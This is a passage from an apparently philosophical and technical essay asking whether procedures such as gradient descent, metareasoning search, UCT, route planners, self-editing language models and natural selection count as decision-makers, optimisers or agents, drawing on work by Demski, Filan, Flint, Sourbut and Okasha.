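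Suppose move A is worth 0.5, and move B is equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 0.7. B is worth 0.4 on average, so a program that stops now plays A and gets 0.5. If it first finds out what B is worth, then half the time it learns that B is worth 0.7 and plays B, and half the time it learns that B is worth 0.1 and plays A. Its expected result is

½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.6

Finding out is therefore worth 0.1. If computing subtracts 0.04, the program still gains 0.06 overall, but if it subtracts 0.12, the program loses 0.02 by computing and should just play A.

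If B were worth either 0.1 or 0.45, finding out which would be worth nothing, because the program would play A in both cases. Sezener (2018) writes in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* that computations are valuable only through changing actions. Alpha-beta pruning in a classical chess program relies on a special case of this. The program skips the position worth 9 because no value for that position could change the move.

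The most informative computation isn't always the most valuable. Tuisov (2026) proves this in *Search as Computation Allocation* with an example of two unknown facts, given here with illustrative numbers. One is the result of a fair coin toss, and a wrong guess about it causes a loss of about 0.01. The other is true with probability 0.1, and a wrong guess causes a loss of about 0.99. Learning the coin toss gives a full bit of information, while learning the other fact gives less than half a bit. But the second is about 20 times as valuable, because it prevents a 10% chance of the larger loss. A program that chooses computations to reduce its uncertainty would look up the coin toss.

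#### Looking only one step ahead

A simple metareasoner calculates the value of each computation as if it had to stop immediately afterwards. Hay and colleagues point out that this makes it stop too early, because changing the choice of move may take several computations.

Suppose move A is again worth 0.5 and move B is a sacrifice with two dangerous replies. Each reply has an independent chance of one half of refuting B, which is worth 0.9 if neither does and 0.1 if either does. If the program checks one reply and finds it harmless, B rises to 0.5, which only ties with A, so one check by itself is worth nothing. But a program that checks the second reply whenever the first is harmless will find a sound sacrifice a quarter of the time and can play A otherwise, so its expected result is ¼ × 0.9 + ¾ × 0.5 = 0.6. It needs 1.5 checks on average. Deducting 0.04 per check, or 0.06 in total, leaves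 a gain of 0.04 over playing A without checking, which the short-sighted program misses.

Even the best policy may compute for a very long time. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, A is worth 0.5 and B succeeds in either one third or two thirds of simulated games. After s successes and f failures, the odds in favour of the higher rate are 2^(s−f), so equal numbers of successes and failures leave the odds where they started. If the utility deducted for each simulation is small enough, the program should then continue. Such runs quickly become improbable as they get longer, and Hay and colleagues prove that the average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the utility deducted for each computation. For the first example, with A at 0.5 and B at 0.1 or 0.7, the limit is 0.1 / 0.04, or 2.5.

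Choosing the best computation itself takes computation. Tuisov notes that doing it exactly is generally as hard as solving the original search problem. A practical program therefore has to estimate the value of its computations with a rule that is quick to compute, and nobody has shown that one such rule works best everywhere.

### How a search program picks what to examine

Monte Carlo tree search is a family of methods that play out many simulated games from the current position and keep the average result for each move. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced a rule called UCT for deciding which move to simulate next. They adapted it from bandit problems, in which a gambler has to divide a number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. At each position in the tree, the program picks the move with the highest value of

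mean + C√(ln N / n)

where the mean is the move's average result so far, n is the number of times the program has tried the move, N is the number of times it has visited the position, and C is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the program has rarely tried. It shrinks as n grows.

Suppose the program has simulated 100 games, 80 with move A, for an average of 0.60, and 20 with move B, for an average of 0.50. With C = 1, the scores are:

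- A: 0.60 + √(4.61 / 80) = 0.84
- B: 0.50 + √(4.61 / 20) = 0.98

The program simulates B next, although A has done better so far. If both averages stay the same, it will keep simulating B until B has had about 40 games.

Suppose that each game counts as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, that only five simulations remain, and that the program will finally play the move with the higher average. B has won 10 of its 20 games. Five more wins would make it 15 out of 25, which only ties with A at 0.60. If A lost all five instead, it would still average 0.56, above B's 0.50. Dividing the five simulations between A and B can't put B ahead either. More simulation is therefore worthless and the program should move at once, but UCT simulates B anyway.

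Hay and colleagues explain this by the difference between a simulation and a bet. A gambler loses real money on a bad machine, so he should avoid machines that seem bad. A simulated loss uses only computing time and may be very useful. UCT treats the two alike, so it explores poor-looking moves too little. It also lacks a rule for when to stop, because the gambler in the bandit problem plays forever.

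UCT also doesn't account for the values of the alternatives. In another of Hay and colleagues' examples, one move is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and a second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, all with equal chances, and examining either move reduces the final payoff by 0.2. With only these two moves, the program should examine the first, because examining the second could not change its choice. Even 0.25 is better than the first move's average of 0. If there is also a third move worth exactly 1, the program should examine the second, because it would switch to the third if the second turned out to be worth 0.25. Adding the third move changes which of the first two the program should examine, but it doesn't change the records UCT would use to score them.

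Tuisov derives UCT from the exact value of a computation to identify what UCT leaves out. Tuisov first considers only one computation ahead, then replaces the effect on the final move with the effect on the best choice at the current position, and replaces the expected improvement with an optimistic guess. The resulting rule takes little computation, but it leaves out how far apart the top moves are, how likely a discovery deep in the tree is to affect the final choice, and the value of new positions that a computation makes available for study.

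Kocsis and Szepesvári prove that UCT's chance of picking the wrong move falls towards zero as the number of simulations grows. That is a good reason to use UCT, but convergence may take a long time. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* shows that UCT can be "over-optimistic" and do very badly in the worst case.

Hay and colleagues also tested the difference in practice, with the Go program Pachi. At the top of the search tree, their version chose which move to simulate next by estimating the value of the information it would gain, and it used UCT below that level. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the program stopped and saved its unused simulations for later moves. In runs of 1,000 games on a 9 × 9 board, this version won up to 64% against the ordinary UCT version. Some of that gain came from saving simulations for later rather than choosing better ones, and the advantage was largest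 at moderate numbers of simulations.

#### The route planner

A route planner also has to choose what to examine next, and the textbook version extends the quickest partial route first. Let g be the travel time to a junction and h an estimate of the time from there to the destination. Tuisov proves that, under strong assumptions, extending the junction with the lowest g + wh, where w is a fixed weight, gives the largest expected improvement. The proof assumes that the program already has a complete route, that every extension takes the same amount of computation and reveals the best route through its junction, and that the estimates are equally unreliable everywhere.

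The textbook planner has no estimate h of the remaining travel time, so it orders junctions as if they were all equally far from the destination. Suppose the destination is ten minutes to the east, one junction is five minutes to the west, and another is six minutes east along the way. The textbook planner extends the western junction first, because 5 is less than 6. A planner with estimates would compare 5 + 15 with 6 + 4 and extend the eastern one first. Neither planner calculates the value of extending a junction, but the second one's ranking comes much closer to what that calculation would give.

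### What the description proves

Any finite procedure fits Tuisov's framework if one judges it only by its final output and the resources its computations use. Its operations become the available computations, their results become observations, and the full record becomes the state. Tuisov calls this observation "intentionally not a theorem-level contribution". For example, a payroll program qualifies, and multiplying hours by pay is one of its actions.

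Li and Malik's version can also describe things that aren't programs. A ball rolling into a valley has a state (its position and speed), an action (its next small movement), a cost (its height) and a policy (gravity). If fitting this description were enough to make something a decision-maker, the ball would be one.

A better test is whether the procedure contains an estimate of what each available step would achieve, and takes the step with the best estimate. The three kinds of procedure in the table differ on this, although all of them fit the same mathematical form:

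| | Fixed gradient descent | Learned update rule | Metareasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What produces the next step | a formula | a trained network | a comparison of possible computations |
| When anyone or anything compared alternatives | when the programmer chose the settings, if at all | during training | at every step |
| What happens if computing becomes more expensive | nothing | nothing, until someone retrains it | it stops earlier |

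One could object that gradient descent's formula already gives the best direction for a small step, so it seems unfair to criticise the procedure for not considering worse ones.

But mathematicians made that comparison once, for all cases, and the loop only applies their result. A calculator that uses the formula for the top of a parabola also finds the best answer without comparing options. The loop's formula also doesn't determine how far to move.

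A small change to the code would meet the objection. Some versions of gradient descent use a "line search", which tries several step sizes before choosing one. Starting from 1.0, step sizes of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25 lead to scores of 0.31, 0.002 and 4, so the program would choose 0.10, which gives the lowest score. This version compares its possible next steps by their results. Adding the comparison takes only a few lines of code, which suggests that it is not a very impressive achievement. It is still a real difference in how the procedure works, which the mathematical form does not show.

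The learned rule is harder to judge. Its training favoured steps with good consequences, so its outputs may be better than those of a program that compares options clumsily. People also do many things well by habit, without weighing alternatives each time, and we don't usually deny that they are acting. But a person can stop and reconsider a habit, which Li and Malik's network can't do unless it has learned to carry out a search.

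### Systems that choose or discover their own updates

Since 2025, researchers have built systems that have much more influence over their own training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) train a language model to write instructions for its own further training. They call the system SEAL and each instruction a "self-edit". A self-edit can contain new training text, or settings such as the learning rate. An ordinary training program carries it out by gradient descent, and the updated model is then tested. Writing the self-edit is the action, and the test result determines the reward.

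In one experiment, the model read a passage, wrote out some of the passage's implications and trained on them, then answered questions without seeing the passage. Its accuracy was 33.5% when it trained directly on the passage and 47.0% when it trained on text it wrote after reinforcement learning. This text also worked better than text written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The 13.5-point gain over training on the passage reflects both the switch to self-written text and the reinforcement learning.

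In another experiment, a small model worked on puzzles from ARC, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. It chose how to transform the example puzzles, for instance by rotating or flipping them, and which training settings to use. Zweiger and colleagues tested five of these self-edits on each of eight new puzzles. Of the 40 self-edits, 29 (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning and 0% when the model saw the examples without any update. However, the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and a configuration designed by people still did better. The experiment shows that a model can learn to choose useful updates from a set of options, but eight hand-picked puzzles can't show how widely this works.

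SEAL compares updates by their results, but mostly during training. For each training puzzle, the system tests 15 self-edits separately and reinforces the ones that lead to a correct answer. The trained model then writes a self-edit without testing it against others. Its input also doesn't include the weights that the self-edit will change. Zweiger and colleagues note that the reward depends on those weights, but that including them isn't feasible. In this respect the trained model resembles Li and Malik's network, though it has a far richer set of possible steps.

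A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system intends to modify itself. This could include arbitrary code that changes how the model runs or rewrites the software around it. But the self-edits in both this work and SEAL are limited to training data and settings, and a fixed program changes the weights.

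#### Discovered learning rules

DiscoRL (Oh et al., 2025) learns the rule for updating an agent. *GREMLIN* (2026) contrasts it with ordinary reinforcement learning. In DQN, a standard algorithm, a person has specified the target for each update as the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. DiscoRL instead learns a "teacher" network, which takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should move towards. DiscoRL trains the teacher by training agents on a collection of games.

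*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that the resulting rule, Disco103, matched or beat human-designed rules on Atari games, the Procgen games, and the survival game Crafter. The paper also points out a complication when two learners have to cooperate, because each internal update to one learner's policy changes what its partner experiences and therefore learns.

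Newer work gets the rules from different sources. *GREMLIN* replaces the human-designed games with 16 randomly generated environments, each a neural network, and leaves open whether longer training would produce a competitive rule. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) searches over whole programs, each of which takes the current weights and the experience so far and returns a change to the weights.

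These discoveries are impressive engineering, but they don't make the discovered rule a decision-maker. Disco103 keeps a memory of earlier steps and is far more complicated than "subtract the gradient times 0.05", but when it runs, it still maps a record to an update. The process that found the rule compared better and worse rules, so the case for calling that process a decision-maker is stronger.

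### Doing a sum in one's head

A metareasoner nearly meets Adlam and colleagues' conditions for an agent. It has a model of what a computation might reveal, evaluates the consequences, and runs the computation with the highest expected value. It is unclear whether running a computation counts as an action. Philosophers debate a similar question about people, under the name of mental action.

Suppose someone multiplies 17 by 6 in their head by adding 60 and 42 to get 102. This could be something they do, like lifting a cup, or something that happens in them, like digestion.

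Galen Strawson thinks that most of a person's thinking happens to them. When someone does a calculation in their head, they can set their mind to the problem and drag it back if it wanders, and those are actions. But the answer just arrives, and they don't bring it about in the way they lift a cup. Alfred Mele separates trying to think of something from its coming to mind. Someone who wants to name seven animals beginning with "g" can't decide in advance that "goat" will occur to them next, but they are doing something when they search for names. Christopher Peacocke goes further and counts calculating and judging as actions in their own right, provided they come from the person's trying. In his view, a person is aware of doing them in much the same way as they are aware of raising an arm.

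Strawson's side can point out that nobody can intend to think "102" before having thought of it, whereas someone can intend to lift a particular cup. But people often intend to find something without knowing what or where it is. Someone who looks for their keys and finds them has done something, although they couldn't have said beforehand where the keys were. Lifting a cup also involves things that just happen, such as particular muscle fibres contracting without anyone choosing them. So the whole calculation may still be an action even though 42 simply comes to mind.

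These philosophers are writing about conscious people, so their views apply only partly to machines. Still, they all allow that directing one's thoughts is something a person does. A metareasoner comes closest to this when it chooses which position to examine, while the value it gets back is more like the 42. The square-root loop does no such directing. A formula produces each new estimate, and the loop cannot switch to a different problem or stop because the answer isn't worth the effort. The analogy therefore supports treating a choice between computations as an action, but not treating every change to a stored number as one.

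### Belief and movement under one principle

Active inference is a theory of the brain, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, that explains changing one's mind and moving one's body by the same principle. As Kapelko (2026) summarises it in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, a living thing has to stay within a narrow range of states. The less probable something it senses is, given its expectations, the greater its "surprise", which is the negative logarithm of that probability. It can reduce surprise by revising its model of the world or by changing the world to fit the model.

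Suppose a person expects a room to be 20 °C, give or take 2 °C, and it is 16 °C. For a bell-shaped distribution, the surprise is a constant plus

(difference)² / (2 × 2²)

which here adds 16 / 8 = 2. If the person decides that 17 °C is normal for this room, the difference falls to 1 and the added surprise to 0.125. If they turn on the heating and the room reaches 19 °C, the added surprise also falls to 0.125. The calculation treats the two responses as equally good.

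This seems to favour calling internal updates actions. The square-root loop revises an estimate to make a number smaller, which looks like half of what a living thing does. But someone in a cold room who only revises their expectations stays cold. To explain why anyone would turn on the heating, the theory must include some expectations that a living thing can't give up, such as that its body will stay near 37 °C. Revising expectations and moving are then no longer interchangeable, because only movement can deal with a falling body temperature.

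Like the decision-problem form, the theory applies too easily. With suitable probabilities, the ball in the valley counts as "expecting" to be at the bottom and reducing its surprise by rolling there.

Kapelko proposes a narrower definition of agency as a balance between curiosity and "empowerment". A system has high empowerment if it has many options and each has a predictable effect. A loop with a fixed formula has only one possible next step, so its empowerment is zero. This matches the conclusion from metareasoning but adds little support for it, since Kapelko concedes that the definition "rests on rather weak formal grounds".

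### Verdict on the examples

| | Fits the form of a decision problem | Ranks its possible next computations | Ranks them by expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root loop | yes | no | no |
| Training run with fixed settings | yes | no | no |
| Chess program with minimax | yes | no, but it skips some that can't matter | no |
| Chess program with UCT | yes | yes | only roughly |
| Route planner | yes | yes | only if all junctions are equally far from the destination |
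| Thermostat | yes | no | no |

The classical chess program deliberates about moves but not about its own computations, because it works through the positions in a set order. A program that uses UCT comes closer to deliberating about both. A full metareasoner would make decisions about its own computations even if it never moved a piece, so acting only on its own data doesn't rule out a procedure as a decision-maker. Ordinary gradient descent is not a decision-maker because it has no alternatives to decide between.

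## Whether the procedure searches, reacts or controls

Gradient descent and thermostats both reach good results without comparing alternatives, whereas a chess program examines many positions and discards nearly all of them. People call all three "optimisers", but you can't tell from a good result which kind of process produced it. The difference matters in new circumstances, where a search can find a move nobody has seen before but a thermostat can still only switch the heating on or off.

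### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski splits optimisation into two kinds. A selection process tries options, gets a score for each one, and outputs a single choice at the end. Trying a bad option wastes only computation. A control process follows one path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, gets readings as it flies, but it can't fly ten routes and keep the best, and each turn affects which turns are still possible.

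Selection is easier to measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimisation by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Suppose a program has to pick a number between 0 and 2 and ends up within 0.001 of the square root of two. A random pick would land there about once in a thousand times, which makes roughly 10 bits of optimisation, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. For a thermostat, someone first has to decide what it might have done instead. It looks excellent next to a heater that is always off, but perhaps only slightly better than a heater on a timer. Demski therefore considers the measurement fairly objective for selection and very subjective for control. (Selection involves some choice too, because with a range of 0 to 200 the same answer would be worth nearly 17 bits.)

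A chess program playing a game is both a selector and a controller. It is a controller because it gets only one game and every move affects the result. It is a selector because, before each move, it examines many continuations and can drop any of them without loss. Demski notes that the best way we know to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. Such a program can succeed at selection or control and fail at the other, because its search finds the best move according to its world model, while the result of the game depends on how the real opponent plays.

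### Three criteria

Demski looks for a criterion that would make the distinction precise, and tries three.

**Perfect feedback** does not determine whether a procedure is selection or control. A search can get an exact score for any option, while a controller learns the full outcome only when it is too late to change it. But a training run that uses small random batches gets noisy slopes, and a chess program can only approximate the value of a move, yet Demski regards both as selection. A thermostat with a flawless thermometer would still be a controller.

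Independence between choices isn't enough to make a procedure a search. Trying one option in a search doesn't affect how good the others are, whereas a chess move changes the value of all later moves. But choices are also independent in a bandit problem, where a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines. His earlier plays don't change any machine's average payout, yet he still has a control problem because he loses real money on bad plays.

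In offline optimisation only the final result matters, so a training run can produce useless networks for a million steps as long as the last one is good. In online optimisation every result along the way matters. A company would hesitate to train a network by gradient descent on its live website, because performance can fall sharply before it improves.

Demski likes the offline–online criterion best, but natural selection doesn't fit it. He regards natural selection as an obvious case of selection, yet it looks more like an online process, since organisms live and die throughout and there is no final output. One reader replied that it may be a bad example of selection, because it can only modify existing organisms, and how well a variant does depends on what evolved earlier, as other organisms make up much of its environment. That seems right, and the criterion looks much better without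 this counterexample.

More generally, the difference between selection and control feels to Demski like the one between a map and the territory, and he ends by suggesting that they may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. The square-root loop supports this suggestion, because the same code can be analysed either way. If someone only wants an accurate answer, only the last estimate matters, and the loop is an offline procedure. Li and Malik's version of the problem adds up a penalty for every estimate along the way, which makes it a control problem.

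### How a search controls itself

An efficient search has to control its own computations. Each evaluation uses processing power that the program can't get back, so the program can't undo its choice of what to evaluate next. Metareasoning programs make this choice by estimating the benefit of each computation. Other algorithms model how scores vary across the options and use the model to pick which to test next. If each test takes a lot of time or resources, such as a week in a laboratory, it can even be worthwhile for the controller that directs the search to run its own search for the best series of tests.

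Gradient descent evaluates only small changes to its current candidate. Demski compares such local methods to a controller placed inside a search to make it more efficient. The square-root loop consists only of this controller, since no outer stage collects the candidates and picks one.

The lack of a search isn't necessarily a weakness. Another reader of the essay gave the example of a hot tub at 60 °F that should be at 102 °F. The heater could be switched on and off in countless patterns, but none beats leaving it on until the water is warm enough. An engineer who knows that doesn't need to search. The reader concluded that people search when they can't work out the right control rule. Demski replied that search works best when one knows a situation very well. In chess, for example, the rules are fully known, but nobody has a formula for the best move.

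### Looking inside: the bottle cap

Demski was responding to a narrower definition of an optimiser, from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Under this definition, an optimiser searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what its behaviour achieves. Training algorithms and planning algorithms both qualify. A trained image classifier generally doesn't, although a network could in principle learn to run a search of its own.

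Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* uses an example, which Demski had thought of in conversation, to show why we should look inside a system when deciding whether it optimises. Suppose we say that a system optimises something if there is much more of it than there would be if the system were absent or did something random. By this standard, a bottle cap optimises the amount of water in the bottle, because it keeps in far more water than no cap or a cap with a hole in it would. But the cap is only a rigid piece of plastic, and the person who designed it did the optimising.

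One could exclude the cap by saying that "rigid object" is a simpler description of it than "optimiser". Filan's other example, his liver, is harder to exclude because it is very complicated. He couldn't live or earn money without it, so it greatly raises his bank balance, but it would be silly to say that it is optimising his bank balance. A reader suggested that systems like this are products of an optimiser and can be recognised by the same increase in the objective. Filan replied that, by this test, the Earth's crust would be the product of something that optimises the number of Holiday Inns.

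The standard can also exclude systems that do search, as Filan points out in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The title refers to Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments about people who are responsible for what they do although they couldn't have done otherwise. A similar case is a chess program with an equally strong backup that takes over if the first program fails. Removing the first program wouldn't change the number of wins, even though that program searches for winning moves.

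Good results are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for something to be an optimiser. This doesn't prove that search is the right criterion instead. Filan counts gradient ascent, the uphill version of gradient descent, as optimisation because he can tell that each iteration improves the score a little. In the square-root loop, whether each iteration does so depends on the step size, so someone who reads the code still has to work out what it will achieve.

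Requiring an explicit objective causes a different problem. Flint's square-root code never uses the score it calculates. If somebody changed the 2 to a 3 only on the line that calculates the slope, the loop would settle on 1.732, the square root of three, while the score line still described the square root of two. The explicit objective would then misdescribe what the loop does. Large training programs usually derive the slopes from the cost function automatically, so this mismatch is less likely there.

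Hubinger and colleagues' definition also excludes some impressive systems. A missile may track its target with a simple world model and steer by a formula, without considering alternatives. A plant reaches water and light in complicated surroundings, with no explicit target inside it. Demski thinks such controllers could be badly misaligned with what people want, even though they couldn't plan to deceive anyone. A test for heavy computation might also miss them, because they don't search.

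One of Hubinger's co-authors explained the paper's focus on search in a reply to Demski. Given a very different input, a search process will still look for an output that scores well, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. The co-author had "fairly low confidence" in this argument, and added that it would be good to have a definition based purely on behaviour, since behaviour causes the damage. The paper says that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. When Filan later looked back at his post, he knew of no definition that avoided his counterexamples and could be checked by examining a system's internal workings.

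### Proposing, promoting and acting

A definition based on search still has to specify what makes a process a search. Sourbut (2022), in *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour*, breaks a decision into three stages:

- Proposal produces one or more candidates.
- Promotion raises or lowers the candidates by some criterion.
- Action turns the result into activity.

Sourbut calls a process a reaction if it only ever produces one candidate, because promotion then has no alternatives to choose between. A process with two or more candidates is proper deliberation. If the system can go through the same stages again after acting, the repeated process is a controller.

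A single step of gradient descent is a reaction, because the procedure computes one update from the gradient and applies it without comparing alternatives. Repeating the step makes the procedure a controller that moves towards lower scores. A line search adds a small amount of deliberation by testing several step sizes.

Natural selection does deliberate in this sense. Mutations produce candidate variants, and those that survive and reproduce better become more common. Sourbut distinguishes this process, which happens in each generation, from evolution, the controller that results from repeating it. An ant colony works similarly. Ants try different paths and lay scent when they find food, and other ants follow the strongest trails. No ant has to compare the paths, so a system can deliberate in this sense even if no part of it has an overview of the options.

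A program could also find the square root of two by mutation. Starting from 1.0, it might randomly propose 0.8, 1.1 and 1.3, which score 1.85, 0.62 and 0.10, and keep 1.3 because its score is the lowest. Unlike gradient descent, this program compares alternatives. With many numbers to adjust, though, gradient descent is far more efficient. In a network with a billion weights, a small step in a random direction typically changes the score by about 1/30,000 as much as a step of the same length along the slope, and half of such steps make the score worse. Sourbut's explanation is that gradient descent makes such good proposals that it doesn't need to choose between them. The number of options a system considers therefore indicates very little about how powerful it is.

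Sourbut calls the analysis speculative and admits that reactions include almost everything. Even a rock counts, because it always "proposes" what a rock would do. Distinguishing systems with several candidates from those with only one is more useful, but having several is an easy condition to meet. Skalse's table-based learning system meets it by picking the action with the highest entry, although Skalse finds no optimisation algorithm inside the system.

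### Overwriting the estimate

Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move from any of a large set of configurations, the "basin of attraction", towards a smaller set of target configurations, even if disturbed on the way. The system includes both the thing doing the optimising and the thing being optimised. For a gradient-descent program, the configurations are physical states of the entire computer.

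This definition easily excludes the bottle cap. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. There is also nothing to return any water that escapes.

Flint's test for the square-root program is to overwrite the current estimate while the loop is running. Most computer programs would crash or give a wrong answer if somebody replaced an important variable with an arbitrary number. Flint claims that this one will still find the square root of two. As with the starting point, though, the result depends on the number. With his step size of 0.001, the arithmetic gives these results:

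| Estimate overwritten with | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | it returns to 1.414 |
| −1 | it goes to −1.414 |
| 0 | the slope is zero, so the loop stops and leaves 0 |
| 17 | it jumps to −2.5, then goes to −1.414 |
| 25 | it jumps to −37, then to 170, and grows until the program crashes |

Each pass multiplies the estimate x by 1 − 0.004(x² − 2). If x is positive and below about 15.9, this factor is positive, so x stays positive and settles on 1.414. Above about 15.9, x changes sign. If x is above about 22.4 or below about −22.4, each jump is larger than the last.

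Flint's claim therefore needs a limit, but his definition doesn't need to change. He allows for several targets, as when a valley has more than one low point, and he says that every basin has an edge. If both square roots count as targets, the program is an optimising system for nearly all estimates between −22.4 and 22.4, but if only the positive root counts, the basin is much smaller. Flint's later example of gradient descent assumes a "convex" objective, one shaped like a single bowl, so it doesn't have two separate low points. The square-root objective has two bowls with a hump between them that peaks at zero.

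### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint describes optimising systems by three measures.

**Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom after a push, but a barrier will stop it. A capable robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the valley with a robot is more robust. The square-root program is robust to changes in one variable, within the limits in the table.

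**Duality** is how cleanly one can separate the part that optimises from the part it optimises. A robot moving a vase is highly dual, but a growing tree is not, because no part of it optimises the rest. Dual systems often cope well with damage to the part being optimised but badly with damage to the optimiser. The square-root program, for example, recovers from most changes to the estimate, but if somebody overwrites the step size with 0.25, any small error in the estimate roughly triples at each pass.

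A system is **retargetable** if a tiny change would give it a different target and leave it equally robust. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase elsewhere, whereas making a ball roll to a different place would require reshaping the valley. Flint suggests that retargetability may point to something like an agent, but it can't be enough for agency, because changing one digit makes the square-root program find the square root of three, and turning a dial changes a thermostat's target.

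Surprisingly, neither the chess program nor the route planner corrects the changed value in the overwriting test. In the earlier chess tree, move A was worth 3 and move B was worth 2. If someone overwrites B's finished value with 4, the rest of that search leaves the 4 in place and the program plays B. If someone changes the back road's finished total from 31 minutes to 40, the route planner shows the 37-minute motorway.

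A chess program that uses UCT recovers better from damage to its data. Suppose it has recorded an average of 0.60 for move A, and an average of 0.50 for move B from 20 simulated games. If someone changes B's average to 0.90 and B keeps winning half its simulations, B's average will fall to 0.60 after 60 more games and then drop below A's. So comparing alternatives and recovering from damaged data do not always go together. When the change is on the board, any competent chess program recovers. If someone moves one of its pawns during the game, it searches from the new position and continues to play for a win.

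### Internal search and outward optimisation

A commenter on *Selection vs Control* argued that internal search is a special case of outward optimisation in Flint's sense. A search reliably pushes a computer's memory towards states that contain a good answer, so the computer is an optimising system.

A critic objected that a search always relies on a world model, which may be wrong. Suppose a bridge closed this morning but the route planner's map still shows it as open. The planner finds the best route on its map, but the driver ends up at a barrier. The search succeeded without optimising the driver's journey. It counts as optimisation only if one draws the system's boundary around the computer's memory, and whether it affects anything outside that boundary is then a separate question.

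The critic also pointed out that some optimisers don't approach their answer gradually. To minimise (x − 3)², a program can set the slope, 2(x − 3), to zero and solve to get x = 3, without producing a series of improving estimates that a disturbance could interrupt. The defender answered that one can still treat the computer's initial state as the starting point. But the program ends in a different kind of state, so it isn't clear that the target is a smaller part of the set of starting states.

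The critic has the stronger case. The damaged chess tree supports it, because minimax is clearly a search but doesn't recover when someone changes its values. Some systems both search internally and optimise outwardly, but a system can do either without the other. For example, a thermostat controls a room's temperature without searching, while a route planner with an old map searches but doesn't shorten anyone's journey.

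### Whether optimisation is enough for agency

*The ground of optimization* counts a tree as an optimising system but not as a goal-directed agent. One reviewer complains that Flint never explains the difference, and proposes that agency is optimisation plus learning. On this account, an agent can steer towards its goal in any of a class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without this requirement, the reviewer argues, a theory of the risks from optimisation would have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions.

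The requirement excludes the ball in the valley, but whether it excludes gradient descent is less clear. A general-purpose version accepts any smooth function and moves downhill by measuring slopes as it goes, without needing the function's shape in advance. In a weak sense it can handle many environments, but it doesn't get better at handling them, which is part of what people usually mean by learning.

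Another proposal is that an agent must both search and control. This fits a person who considers several routes to work and then walks one of them. It excludes the thermostat, which doesn't search, and the route planner, which doesn't drive the car. It would also exclude a missile that steers by a formula. Demski suspects that systems become agent-like at some stage before search, so he would probably find this requirement too strict.

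The proposal also depends on what counts as the environment. If the search tree does, even a UCT program that analyses a single position both searches and controls.

### Natural selection as an agent

Biologists have a similar problem with natural selection, which produces well-designed organisms without a designer. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha examines their habit of describing evolution in terms of agents and goals. According to Wilson's review of the book, Okasha separates two uses of this language. In one, the agent is a product of natural selection, as when a biologist says that a cactus grows spines to protect itself from animals. In the other, the agent is natural selection itself, as when people say that it "wants" fit organisms. Okasha thinks the first use is well grounded, but that the second often goes too far and causes confusion. According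 to a summary of his later paper, *Concepts of Agency in Biology* (2023), biologists typically apply "as-if" agency to organisms, and sometimes to genes or groups, but not to the evolutionary process.

One reason for caution is that natural selection doesn't always increase fitness. Okasha concludes that no general theoretical argument shows that it maximises fitness, so the evidence has to be examined case by case. Suppose, for example, that animals that cooperate leave three offspring each. A cheat among cooperators leaves five, so cheating spreads. Once all of them cheat, each leaves only one, and a lone cooperator would leave none. Selection favoured the fitter variant at every stage, but average fitness fell from three to one, an outcome that an agent that wanted fit organisms would be unlikely to choose.

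Okasha counts an organism as an agent only if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single goal, its fitness. Some flowering plants partly fail this test because they carry genes in their mitochondria (the parts of a cell that release energy) that make their male organs sterile. Sterility doesn't serve the plant's fitness, but it helps these genes spread, so Okasha attributes the goal to the genes. Wilson objects that purposes are rarely completely unified. People have conflicting desires and are still agents, so a plant could be one agent despite some disorder.

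The biologist Andy Gardner thinks Okasha pays too little attention to why scientists describe organisms as agents. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, argues that this description is justified if it leads to testable predictions. A biologist who asks what form of a trait would be best has to specify whose goal the trait would serve. Gardner's answer comes from Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of natural selection, published in 1930. He reads the theorem as identifying the individual organism as the agent and its own fitness as the goal, not as predicting perfect organisms. When relatives affect one another, the goal becomes "inclusive fitness", which also counts the organism's effects on its relatives.

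Even this doesn't always settle where the agent is. A white blood cell that swallows a bacterium can be described as an agent or as part of the body's response to infection. The interests of the cell and the body coincide, so both descriptions give the same predictions, and Gardner accepts both. But he and Okasha both apply the language of agency to things that natural selection has produced.

Their distinction carries over to machine learning. The training run corresponds to natural selection and the trained network to an organism, so evidence that the network is an agent isn't automatically evidence that the training run is one, or vice versa. The comparison isn't exact, because the objective in an ordinary training run stays fixed. The ten drilling points don't change when the network improves, whereas the cheats changed what it took to be fit. Saying that a training run aims at a low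 error is therefore less misleading than saying that natural selection aims at fitness.

### Verdict on the examples

| | Selection or control (Demski) | Reaction or deliberation (Sourbut) | Recovers if someone overwrites its data (Flint) |
|---|---|---|---|
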